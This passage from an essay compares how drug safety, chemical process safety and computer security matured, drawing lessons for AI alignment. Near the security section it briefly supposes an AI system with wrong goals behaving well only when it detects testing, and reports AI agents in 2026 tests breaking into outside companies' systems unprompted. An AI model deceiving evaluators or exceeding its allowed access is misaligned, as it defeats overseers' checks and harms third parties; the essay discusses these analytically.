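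The rule applies only to harms that do not happen without the drug. An increase in a common harm is much harder to detect, as the case of rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows. The FDA approved it in May 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, enough to rule out a wholly new harm affecting more than about 1 in 1,700 users.

In 2000 Merck published a trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with arthritis. There were 20 heart attacks with rofecoxib, including three that the published paper left out, and 4 with naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so it could not show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or rofecoxib had caused them. A trial with a placebo settled the question in 2004. There were 1.50 heart attacks,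 strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year with rofecoxib and 0.78 with the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that September, after more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The excess risk with rofecoxib was 0.72 per 100 patients per year, or about 1 in 140. If the drug had caused a disease that patients would not otherwise get, at that same rate, following about 420 patients for a year would have given a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. But people also have heart attacks without the drug, so a trial would have needed to follow about 3,400 patients in each group for a year to have even an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

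Reports from doctors were little help, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to blame a painkiller. A baby born with almost no arms is unusual enough that a doctor would look for a cause. In 2007 Congress let the FDA order companies to run further safety studies after approval, and told it to build a system for searching the medical and insurance records of millions of people. User reports to an AI company have the same weakness as doctors' reports. Users will notice a bizarre failure quickly, but they might not notice a small increase in mistakes that people already make.

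### When the monkeys were fine

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate certain immune cells. Two others received a placebo. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so the last man received his at about the time the first fell ill. By the next day all six were critically ill, because their immune cells had released large amounts of signalling proteins that damaged their organs. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of several fingers.

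Scientists at a British government laboratory reported the likely reason in 2010. The human immune cells that reacted most strongly carry the receptor that TGN1412 attaches to, but the matching cells in the monkeys do not, so no dose would have revealed the danger in those animals. By then regulators had changed the rules for first trials in people. Researchers now base the first dose of a risky drug on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, and give it to one volunteer and wait before treating the next.

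The harm stopped at six people because a drug affects only those who take it. A small trial of an AI system offers the same protection only if the system can't affect anyone outside the trial.

Cases like TGN1412 have strengthened the argument for replacing animal tests. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) argues that lawmakers adopted these tests in haste in 1938 and that nobody ever showed that they predict harm to people. That seems too harsh, because animal tests would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous. Thalidomide also caused similar birth defects in rabbits when researchers tested it on them after its withdrawal, so the mistake with that drug was partly testing too few species.

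In December 2022 Congress allowed companies to use alternatives to animal tests before human trials, such as tests on human cells or computer models. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibodies. That December it proposed dropping or shortening long monkey studies for many antibodies. Britain published a strategy for replacing animal tests in November 2025.

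The TGN1412 case gives these plans some support. By 2007 scientists could reproduce the reaction in human blood cells by fixing the antibody to a surface. But the company's tests on human cells had shown no danger, and the scientists who found the right test already knew what reaction they were looking for. The new methods will need to predict reactions that nobody has seen yet, and we have little experience of how often they do.

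### Dating drug safety

*An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon et al., 2018) traces the monitoring of side effects back to 1848, when 15-year-old Hannah Greener died near Newcastle after a doctor gave her chloroform to remove a toenail. Doctors then began to discuss whether the new anaesthetic was safe.

| Maturity marker | When drug safety reached it | Years after 1848 |
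|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | Death under chloroform, 1848 | 0 |
| Failure predictable before sale | Randomised trials, from 1948; controlled studies compulsory in the United States, 1962 | 100 to 114, for common harms |
| Binding standard | US proof of safety, 1938; proof of effectiveness, 1962 | 90 to 114 |
| Independent investigation or inspection | FDA review of new drugs, 1938; Yellow Card scheme, 1964 | 90 to 116 |
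| Low harm, sustained while designs change | Arguably since the mid-1960s in rich countries, with rofecoxib as a large exception | about 116, or not yet |

This makes drug safety about as slow to mature as boiler and bridge safety. But there were few powerful new drugs before the 1930s, and if we count from the first sulfa drugs in 1935, the same progress took about 30 years.

The delay in adopting randomised trials is harder to excuse. Matthews describes a randomised trial from 1835 in which sceptical doctors in Nuremberg shuffled numbered vials of a homeopathic solution and a neutral one, and neither they nor the volunteers knew who had received which. The streptomycin trial came 113 years later, and the Nuremberg doctors already had any equipment it used to allocate patients. Researchers kept using alternation for many years after that, and Hill's own textbook recommended it until 1955.

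Diethylene glycol, the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide, still kills people. In late 2022, health officials reported that cough syrups contaminated with it and a related solvent had killed more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*. A manufacturer can detect the contamination with a routine laboratory test of the ingredients, but 85 years after the elixir poisonings, safeguards against it had still not been adopted everywhere.

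## What hazard reviews and public inquiries achieved in chemical plants

Chemical engineers can test a new process in a small pilot plant, but they can't learn from it what happens when a pipe breaks in a plant that holds a thousand times as much. Since the 1960s they have therefore checked designs for hazards on paper before building. Accidents still happened, and several of the worst led to public inquiries. Some of the findings became law.

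People knew long before the 1960s that a chemical works could destroy a town. On 21 September 1921, workers at Oppau in Germany used small explosive charges to loosen a hardened heap of fertiliser, as they had done some 20,000 times before. About a tenth of the 4,500 tonnes exploded and killed more than 500 people. By the rule of three, 20,000 safe blasts show only that the risk is probably below 1 in 6,700 per blast if conditions stay the same. But the company had recently changed how it dried the fertiliser, which probably made it easier to detonate.

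### Taking one pipe through the guide words

In 1963 the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) was designing a plant to make phenol. Money was short, and some staff worried that the designers had cut too much from the design. Three people spent three days a week for four months going through the drawings and asking what could go wrong at each point. They found many hazards that nobody had foreseen, and ICI developed their approach into the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP.

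A HAZOP team usually includes a designer, somebody who will run the plant, and a leader with no stake in the design. The team examines one section of pipe at a time, starting by stating what it is meant to do. They then combine guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "as well as" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For each combination, they ask what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the existing protection is enough.

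Suppose a pump moves a liquid from a storage tank to a reactor, where it gives off heat as it reacts.

| Guide words | Possible cause | What would follow | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Someone leaves a valve closed | The pump overheats | Stop the pump automatically |
| More flow | The control valve sticks open | The reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it | Add a separate shut-off triggered by temperature |
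| More pressure | Someone closes the valves at both ends of a full pipe, and the sun warms it | The liquid expands and bursts the pipe | Fit a small relief valve |
| Reverse flow | The pump stops while the reactor is under pressure | The reacting mixture flows back into the storage tank | Fit a one-way valve and a temperature alarm on the tank |
| As well as | Water gets into the tank | Depends on the chemical, and could be violent | Remove every permanent connection to a water supply |

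The guide words can help a team identify an accident that has never happened, which is the method's main advantage over learning from past disasters. But a HAZOP has the same blind spot as a fault tree, and it gives no probabilities. It also requires a drawing in which every part has a stated purpose, and nobody has such a drawing for a neural network.

### Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal

The plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire made an ingredient of nylon by blowing air through hot cyclohexane, a highly flammable liquid, in six connected reactors. In March 1974 staff found a long crack in the fifth reactor. They removed it and joined the fourth to the sixth with a 20-inch pipe, which had flexible metal bellows at each end and two bends because the openings were at different heights. The pressure pushed on each 28-inch opening with a force of about 35 tonnes, and because the openings were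 not level, the two forces twisted the pipe instead of cancelling out. Nobody calculated this twisting effect, and the only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor.

A pipe added to the Flixborough chemical plant in England gave way on Saturday 1 June 1974. Tens of tonnes of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. On a weekday, hundreds more would have been at work. The pipe was connected with bellows in a way the manufacturer's guide warned against, but the site's only qualified mechanical engineer had left and the company had not replaced him. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) of the original design would not have helped, because the pipe was added later. In 1975 the court of inquiry recommended that companies design and test changes to a plant as carefully as the plant itself.

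Early on Saturday 10 July 1976, workers at Seveso in northern Italy stopped a batch of trichlorophenol, used to make weedkiller, because the plant was closing for the weekend. They turned off the stirrer and left the mixture to cool. The steam that heated the reactor was much hotter than usual, because it came from a turbine running at low load that morning. The hot upper wall of the reactor warmed the surface of the liquid enough to start a slow reaction, which sped up as it produced more heat. About seven hours later a safety disc burst, as designed, and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product.

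The 1976 accident at Seveso, Italy, killed nobody immediately, but about 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. Officials began evacuating the worst-affected area only after two weeks. Reactors making the same chemical had already run out of control in West Virginia in 1949, Germany in 1953 and England in 1968. But chemists thought this mixture was stable up to about 230°C, and they discovered a slow reaction that began at about 180°C only after the accident. In 1982 the European Community adopted the Seveso Directive, which required owners of the most dangerous sites to identify possible major accidents, show the authorities how they would prevent them, and make sure that neighbours knew what to do.

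The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, stored methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of the chemical. The liquid heated and boiled, and the gas spread over the crowded neighbourhoods nearby. Managers had turned off the tank's refrigeration months earlier. Workers had disconnected the flare that should have burned escaping gas, and the scrubber could not have neutralised so much of it. The state government later put the deaths at 3,787, and other estimates exceed 15,000.

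How the water got into the tank is still disputed. Many investigators blame workers who were washing out pipes without first sealing them off from it, while the company blames sabotage. The state government began a judicial inquiry but ended it within about a year. In September 1984, inspectors at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, had warned that a runaway reaction could occur in the methyl isocyanate tanks there. The company did not pass the warning on to Bhopal. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island had not been told about the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

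American chemical engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985 to write and share guidance. After an explosion in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people in 1989, Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to regulate dangerous processes. OSHA's 1992 rule required companies to analyze hazards, using HAZOP or another accepted method, and to repeat the analysis every five years. It also required them to review any change to a plant before making it, which the Flixborough inquiry had recommended 17 years earlier.

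### What you don't have can't leak

Trevor Kletz, a chemist who became ICI's safety adviser in 1968, thought engineers relied too much on adding protective equipment. Alarms, relief valves and scrubbers can fail, or managers can switch them off. In a 1977 lecture, he argued that engineers should instead remove the hazard where they can, a principle now called inherently safer design.

Bhopal is the standard example of a hazard that a different design could have reduced. The plant made methyl isocyanate as an intermediate and later used it up, so the company could have kept far less of it, or made the pesticide by a route that avoids it. The Seveso reactor could not have overheated as it did if its steam had never been hotter than the mixture could stand. Manufacturers once made nitroglycerine in batches of about a tonne, and later in a continuous reactor that held about a kilogram.

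In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes to loosen its rule on chemical accidents. It divides inherently safer measures into four types: using less of a dangerous substance, replacing it, using it under milder conditions, and simplifying the process. The agency accepts that these measures are valuable but doubts that it should require them at existing plants, because a new process can bring hazards that nobody recognises in advance. Keeping less of a chemical on site, for example, may mean more deliveries by road. The change can also be expensive. Some oil refineries use hydrogen fluoride, which is lethal at 30 parts per million, and EPA found estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing a unit that uses it.

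These are good reasons not to impose one solution everywhere, though they are weaker reasons for leaving the decision entirely to owners, who pay for the change but would not bear all the losses from a disaster. Choosing a safer process before building a plant is also much cheaper than replacing one afterwards, so the principle matters most before construction, when engineers have the least operating experience.

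### Whether major accidents became rarer

The EPA figures show the clearest decline. American sites that held large amounts of listed chemicals reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, while the number of sites fell from 12,396 to 11,510. The accident rate fell about 41 percent, from 11.9 to 7.0 per 1,000 sites. If the decline was steady, the rate was halving about every 12 years, somewhat more slowly than the risk of flying.

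This series has serious weaknesses. It relies on owners to report their own accidents. The agency also describes the same two totals in one place as covering all sites and in another as covering only sites under its strictest requirements, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The list of chemicals leaves out ammonium nitrate, which exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas in 2013 and killed 15 people.

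Other accident data look less encouraging. European countries have reported roughly 25 to 30 major accidents a year since 2000, from about 12,000 sites, with no clear trend. The insurance broker Marsh's list of the 100 largest property losses in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries shows no obvious decline either. But plants have become larger and more valuable, and a list based on property damage would leave out Bhopal, where the gas killed thousands of people but did little damage to the plant.

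No chemical plant accident since 1984 has killed nearly as many people as Bhopal. This is only weak evidence that plants have become safer, because even if such a disaster happened once every 40 years on average, there would be about a one in three chance of none between 1984 and 2026.

### A low injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance and overfilled a 170-foot tower. Its level gauge covered only the bottom few feet and wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed. Liquid overflowed into an old vent stack that was open to the air, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit, and injured 180 others.

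In 2004 the refinery reported the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the average for American refineries, although three workers died there that year. Meanwhile, the danger of a large accident was growing. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, found that leaks and spills at the refinery had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. It also found at least eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same kind of stack.

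The CSB urged BP to commission an outside review, which former US Secretary of State James Baker led. His panel examined BP's five American refineries and reported in January 2007 that the company had taken its falling injury rate as a sign that its processes were safe too. Most refinery injuries come from falls, cuts and similar mishaps, and preventing these does not repair a gauge or replace a vent stack. A company that concentrates on its injury rate may neglect such equipment. AI developers who count everyday mistakes could be misled in the same way if disasters have different causes than those mistakes do.

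In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting leaks and other warning signs of a large accident. That April, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which was working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. Managers were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury.

### An investigator and a rule under threat

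Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, and it began work in 1998. It has a budget of around $14 million and fewer than 50 employees, and has made more than 1,000 recommendations, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). It can't fine anyone or write rules, but it can look for causes that don't involve breaking a rule, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance.

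President Trump has repeatedly proposed abolishing the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), arguing that other agencies already do its work. On 26 May 2026, an implosion at a paper mill in Longview, Washington killed 11 people. While CSB investigators were working there, a House committee considered cutting the agency's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million (Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster*). The committee instead approved $14 million (KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026)). The full Congress and the president must still agree to that amount, and a temporary law funds federal agencies only until 11 December 2026 (National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026)). The board is down to two members (SEJ's *Federal Chemical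 Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*).

The EPA's risk management rule has changed direction with each recent president. The original rule of 1996 required owners to analyse their worst possible accident, run a prevention programme and plan for emergencies. In 2017 the agency added a duty for some industries to study safer technologies. It removed this duty in 2019 and restored it in 2024 in a stronger form, which would also require some refineries and chemical plants to adopt at least one protective measure. In February 2026, before the compliance deadline of May 2027, the agency proposed to drop these duties for existing plants and keep only an initial study for new processes. It was still a proposal in August, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

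EPA argues that accidents were already falling and that nobody has shown that these duties prevent accidents. It calculates that the duties would cost the affected plants about $209 million a year, while accidents there cost an average of $278 million a year in 2014–23. The duties would therefore have to prevent about 75 percent of the damage to pay for themselves.

Safety+Health's *EPA’s proposed chemical safety revisions would ‘hinder’ good practices, safety board says* reported that the CSB called the proposal "a significant step backward". Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) correctly objects that the accident figures end before the main 2024 provisions took effect, so they can't show whether those provisions would work. New Jersey has had a similar requirement for years, but its relevant industries have only zero to two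 accidents a year, too few for the agency to draw a conclusion in 2022.

A deeper problem with the cost calculation is that ten years is too short to estimate the average when a few accidents make up most of the total, because the worst kind of accident may not have happened in that time. Six of the 43 refineries with hydrogen fluoride units accounted for 89 percent of the accident costs over the decade. In 2019 an explosion at a Philadelphia refinery released more than 5,000 pounds of hydrogen fluoride and killed nobody, but a similar release in different weather might have been far worse.

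### Dating chemical plants

| Maturity marker | When chemical plants reached it | Years after 1921 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | Oppau, 1921 | 0 |
| Failure predictable before building | HAZOP, 1963, with an industry guide in 1977 | 42 to 56 |
| Binding standard | Seveso Directive, 1982; US process safety rule, 1992 | 61 to 71 |
| Independent investigation or inspection | Flixborough court of inquiry, 1974–75; CSB at work, 1998 | 53 to 77 |
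| Low harm, sustained while designs change | Fewer reported accidents in the United States, no clear trend in Europe | not clearly reached |

Chemical plants took about 70 years to reach the first four markers, longer than nuclear power but shorter than boilers or bridges. Inventing the hazard review took very little of that time. The ICI team did it in four months using only the drawings, so a company could probably have done the same in the 1920s.

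HAZOP's adoption lag in the United States was about 29 years, from the phenol plant to the 1992 rule. The lag for inherently safer design, counted from Kletz's lecture, is 49 years so far, although the idea needs no new science. Union Carbide's plant in Institute, which later belonged to Bayer, kept storing methyl isocyanate after Bhopal. In 2008 an explosion there killed two workers and threw debris toward a tank of the chemical. Bayer stopped making it in 2011.

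## Why computer security is still immature after fifty years

Computer security protects computers from people who deliberately try to read, change or block information without permission, whereas nobody was trying to make the pipe at Flixborough fail. The best evidence on how well security works therefore comes from attacks by hired testers and real intruders.

### What the first testers found

In the 1960s, computers began to serve many people at once through separate terminals, and the US military wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same machines. It set up a task force under Willis Ware in October 1967. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report, concluded that designers could protect a closed system, whose users all had security clearances and worked at guarded terminals, but not yet an open one, with uncleared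 users on unprotected lines. The report placed designers "on the steep part of the learning curve", but many of them could not read it because the government kept it confidential until 1975. Ware had it reissued in 1979 to reach industry and civilian agencies.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel working for the Air Force, found that designers had planned for accidents but dismissed the idea that anyone would deliberately attack a commercial system. The panel thought that adding security afterwards had little chance of working. Some owners had hired "tiger teams" to try to break into their systems, and every team the panel knew of had succeeded. Even if a team failed, the panel added, the owner would not know whether the system was secure.

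The panel proposed a "reference monitor", hardware and software that checks every attempt a program makes to access data. Nobody should be able to tamper with or bypass it, and it should be small enough to prove correct.

Multics, a shared computer system designed with security as a goal from the start in 1965, was the most secure commercial system of its day. When the Air Force asked its manufacturer, Honeywell, to improve its security, Honeywell replied that it was already secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then broke into it to show otherwise, and hid a harmless back door in the software to see whether anyone would notice. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) recounts that Honeywell unknowingly delivered the back door to the Pentagon, and that nobody found it until about a year after the officers' 1974 report, which had hinted at it.

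In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder explained why security is hard to establish. Security aims to prevent all unauthorised use, so a designer has to show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws" and offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

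One of these principles, least privilege, is to give each program and user only the access they need. A program that prints payslips can read salaries but not change them, so a flaw in it can't alter anyone's pay. Another, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless a rule allows it. If designers forget about a file, someone who needs it is locked out and complains. If the system instead allowed access by default, the forgotten file would be open to everyone, and perhaps nobody would notice. A third principle is to keep the protection small and simple, because its flaws don't show up in normal use and people have to find them by reading the code line by line. Saltzer and Schroeder drew these principles from experience and thought they served best as warnings. A designer can't use them to work out how secure a particular system will be.

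### The Orange Book

In August 1976 the Air Force ended its computer security research, including a project to rebuild Multics around a small kernel, the core program that controls all the others. Karger and Schell say the project was going well and was cheap by military standards. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how, over the following years, the government moved from funding such systems to evaluating commercial products.

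The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, sorted systems into seven classes. Class C2, fairly near the bottom, requires users to log in individually and the system to record what they do. Class B2 requires a carefully structured design and some access rules that users can't override. A1, the top class, also requires designers to show mathematically that the design obeys its security rules. According to Chokhani (1992), companies paid to develop the products and the government paid to evaluate them, and one aim was to make trusted products widely available.

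Multics reached class B2 in 1985, but most companies aimed lower. According to *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's blog post, most people never saw a product rated above C2, or the careful design work that the higher classes required. Evaluations could take years, and by the end the company was often selling a newer version. The criteria were also written for standalone computers, just as companies were connecting theirs. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned a C2 rating in 1995, but the rating covered only machines without a network connection.

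Digital Equipment Corporation built a kernel designed to meet class A1 but cancelled it in 1990, before selling it. Karger and Schell, who both worked on such systems, report that most manufacturers say the market won't pay for high security, while customers say nobody has offered it to them in a mainstream product. Honeywell avoided part of this problem by including the Multics security features in every copy, so everyone who wrote programs for Multics had to make them work with those features. Other companies sold security as an optional extra, and many programmers did not know it existed.

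A certificate could also give false comfort. Smith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations* describes encrypted USB drives that all passed a government evaluation, although researchers found in 2009 that many had the same fatal flaw.

### Thirty years later

In 2002 Karger and Schell revisited their Multics report and concluded that "security has gotten worse, not better". Companies were selling systems weaker than Multics for use on the open internet, where they thought even Multics would have been unsafe. Systems had also grown. The core of Multics took up 628 kilobytes in 1973. An example set of security rules for a hardened version of Linux, and the code that enforced them, took up about 1,767 kilobytes, not counting the rest of Linux.

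The 2002 paper "Thirty Years Later: Lessons from the Multics Security Evaluation" called it "unthinkable" that another thirty years would pass without either horrific computer disasters or wide use of the security methods that already existed. Twenty-four years later, neither has quite happened. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, but people still rely on computers for nearly everything. Some of the better methods have slowly reached ordinary products.

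In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot blame part of the slow progress on how researchers work. A break-in proves that a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure. So nobody can refute an expert's claim that a precaution is necessary, because a system that has had no trouble without it might just have been lucky so far. Precautions therefore accumulate, and people seldom drop the useless ones. For decades, many employers made staff change passwords every few months, until the US standards agency NIST advised against it in 2017.

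Herley and van Oorschot also criticise researchers who prove something about a mathematical model and then treat the result as a fact about a real system. They reject the excuse that having opponents exempts security from normal scientific practice. Their advice to researchers seems right, but opponents do make one common scientific tool much less useful.

### Why the field has not matured

Airlines can estimate their risk from past flights because future flights will be much like them. A computer system's past record is much weaker evidence of its security, because an attacker may spend a month looking for an input that breaks it.

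Attackers can also succeed with far less work than defenders need to stop them. The Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson used an example similar to this one in 2001. Suppose a large program has a million flaws, and each takes a billion hours of searching to find on average. An attacker who searches for 1,000 hours will find about one. Defenders who search 100,000 times as long, for 100 million hours, will find about 95,000, but there is less than a 10 percent chance that these include the attacker's flaw.

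Attackers also adapt to each defence. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, describes testing one organisation every year and reporting the same weakness every time. The organisation blocked only the examples in each report, so slightly different ones worked the next year. AI developers could make the same mistake if they train a system not to repeat the bad answers users report but don't fix the cause.

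Alignment also has adaptive opponents. People deliberately try to make AI systems misbehave, and a capable system with the wrong goals might behave well whenever it can tell that it is being tested. Such a system would be as hard to catch as a back door that opens only for a secret password. But a system with the right goals would not be its developers' opponent, whereas good security engineering does not change attackers' goals. How far this explanation applies to alignment therefore depends on whether developers can get a system's goals roughly right before it is capable enough to deceive them.

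Software also keeps changing, so testers never finish. Google found that new code in Android had 3.4 to 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. This problem is probably worse for AI. Developers release new models every few months, and further training can change a model's behaviour in ways they did not intend, so they can't assume last year's test results still hold.

Buyers can't see how secure a product is, because an insecure product may look the same as a secure one until someone attacks it. *Computers at Risk* (National Research Council, 1991) describes independent evaluation as a way for buyers to check manufacturers' claims. AI customers can easily see whether a system follows everyday instructions, and companies compete on that, but customers can't see whether it would still follow instructions in a situation nobody has tested.

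Even when a failure becomes public, the company responsible often bears little of the harm. *Security Mindset* gives the example of the retailer TJX, which had one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but whose share price soon recovered. The customers whose data leaked had to deal with the consequences. This explanation applies almost unchanged to alignment, because an AI disaster could hurt the developer but would do most of its harm to others. Governments could address this without new science. For example, a revised European Union directive lets people claim compensation for defective software sold from December 2026.

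Better incentives alone would not be enough. The US National Security Agency had strong reasons to protect its hacking tools, but someone still obtained them and began publishing them in 2016.

Of the explanations for immature computer security, old code applies least to AI. Hospitals and factories run programs for decades, often because replacing them would be expensive or would interrupt their work, and may never install security fixes. AI companies run most leading models on their own servers and can withdraw one within a day. They can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can keep a copy.

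### Where defenders have succeeded

Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, is the best counterexample to this record. NIST chose an encryption method called AES after an open contest in which researchers tried to break each other's entries. AES became a US standard in 2001, and nobody has published a practical way to break the method itself, which is a better record than any large program has.

Cryptographers have an advantage because their problem is small and exact. An encryption method may fit on a few pages, and everyone agrees on what it would mean to break it. They can still miss flaws, as when two researchers in 2022 broke SIKE, a candidate in a NIST contest that experts had studied for years, in about an hour on one processor core. Intruders also seldom need to break the mathematics, because they can exploit mistakes in the software around it.

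The seL4 kernel comes closest to what the 1972 panel wanted. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what their specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took 11 person-years, plus about nine more for the tools and methods behind it. Linux has about 40 million lines. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, a proof for Linux would take about 50,000 person-years, and probably more, since larger programs have more parts that can affect one another.

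The seL4 proof also held up against attack. The US defence research agency DARPA hired testers to attack an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. Even when the testers started with control of one part of the helicopter's software, they couldn't reach the flight controls.

The original proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. But in 2018 researchers revealed that most modern processors could leak secrets through small differences in timing, a kind of leak the proof did not cover. A proof also needs an exact specification to compare the code with, and nobody has written one for "does what its users intend". Alignment researchers therefore could not copy this method even with 50,000 people.

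Using memory-safe programming languages takes less work than proving things about a whole program. In older languages such as C, a mistake can make a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and intruders can often exploit this. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Google began to favour such languages for new Android code around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and their yearly number fell from 223 to fewer than 50. Other improvements may have helped, but this is some of the best evidence that a company can remove most of a class of flaws from a large product.

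Careful work can also make ordinary software very reliable. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) cites the Space Shuttle's control software, which had very few errors in flight, as proof that unreliable software is not technically inevitable. However, nobody was trying to break into the Shuttle. She considers the number of intrusions into today's systems "appalling and unacceptable".

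### More flaws and faster searches

The main public list of software vulnerabilities gained about 6,500 entries in 2016 and about 48,000 in 2025. In April 2026 NIST reported that submissions in the first three months of the year were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, and stopped analysing every entry in detail. More people are now examining more software, so the increase doesn't measure how much more dangerous computers have become. Security has no equivalent of airline deaths per boarding, so nobody can draw a similarly reliable trend.

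AI systems now do a growing share of the search for software flaws. In the final of a DARPA contest in August 2025, automated systems found 86 percent and repaired 68 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic limited access to the model and gave it first to organisations that maintain important software.

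Attackers use AI too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used an earlier Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. During tests in 2026, AI agents also broke into outside companies' systems without anyone telling them to.

Which side benefits more depends partly on how many flaws there are. If a program has a million flaws, as in the earlier example, defenders can't find them all before an attacker finds one, but they might if there are only a few hundred. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found in one release of its Firefox browser, and hopes that defenders can eventually find nearly all vulnerabilities before attackers do. That would remove much of the attacker's advantage in programs whose owners install repairs quickly, but it would help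 less at a hospital running software that nobody maintains any more.

### Dating computer security

| Maturity marker | When computer security reached it | Years after 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | US military task force, 1967 | 0 |
| Failure predictable before building | seL4, 2009, for one small kernel and under stated assumptions | 42, but not for ordinary software |
| Binding standard | Orange Book, 1983, for some government purchases; EU Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027 | 16, or 60 |
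| Independent investigation or inspection | US government evaluations of products, from the mid-1980s; Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 | about 17, or 55 |
| Low harm, sustained while designs change | Not reached | more than 59 |

The date given for independent investigation overstates the field's progress. The US government modelled the Cyber Safety Review Board on the agency that investigates air crashes, but gave the board no power to demand evidence and dismissed all its members in January 2025.

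Computer security has had long lags in both discovery and adoption. The 1972 panel proposed a core small enough to prove correct, and the seL4 proof came 37 years later, a long discovery lag for one small program. For memory errors, most of the delay was in adoption. Karger and Schell point out that the programming language and hardware of Multics made the most common kind of memory error unlikely in the early 1970s. Google began to favour memory-safe languages for Android almost fifty years later, and much new software is still written in C.

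## Whether accidents or theory taught engineers to be safe

Karger and Schell complained that the computer industry already had better security methods but did not use them. Accident investigators in other fields make similar complaints, and this has led to a dispute about how safety sciences advance.

One view is that engineers learn safety from disasters. The Space Review's *Actually, we need more successful failures* traces many rocket launch procedures directly to earlier launch failures. The other view is that most disasters come from dangers somebody already knew about. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the dangers behind Three Mile Island, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger "were well-known beforehand but not acted upon", and they expect AI companies to make the same mistake.

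If the first view is right, a field can't become safe much before it has had its disasters. If the second is right, most of the deaths were avoidable with the knowledge of the time, and the delay was in getting people to use it.

### Was the danger described beforehand?

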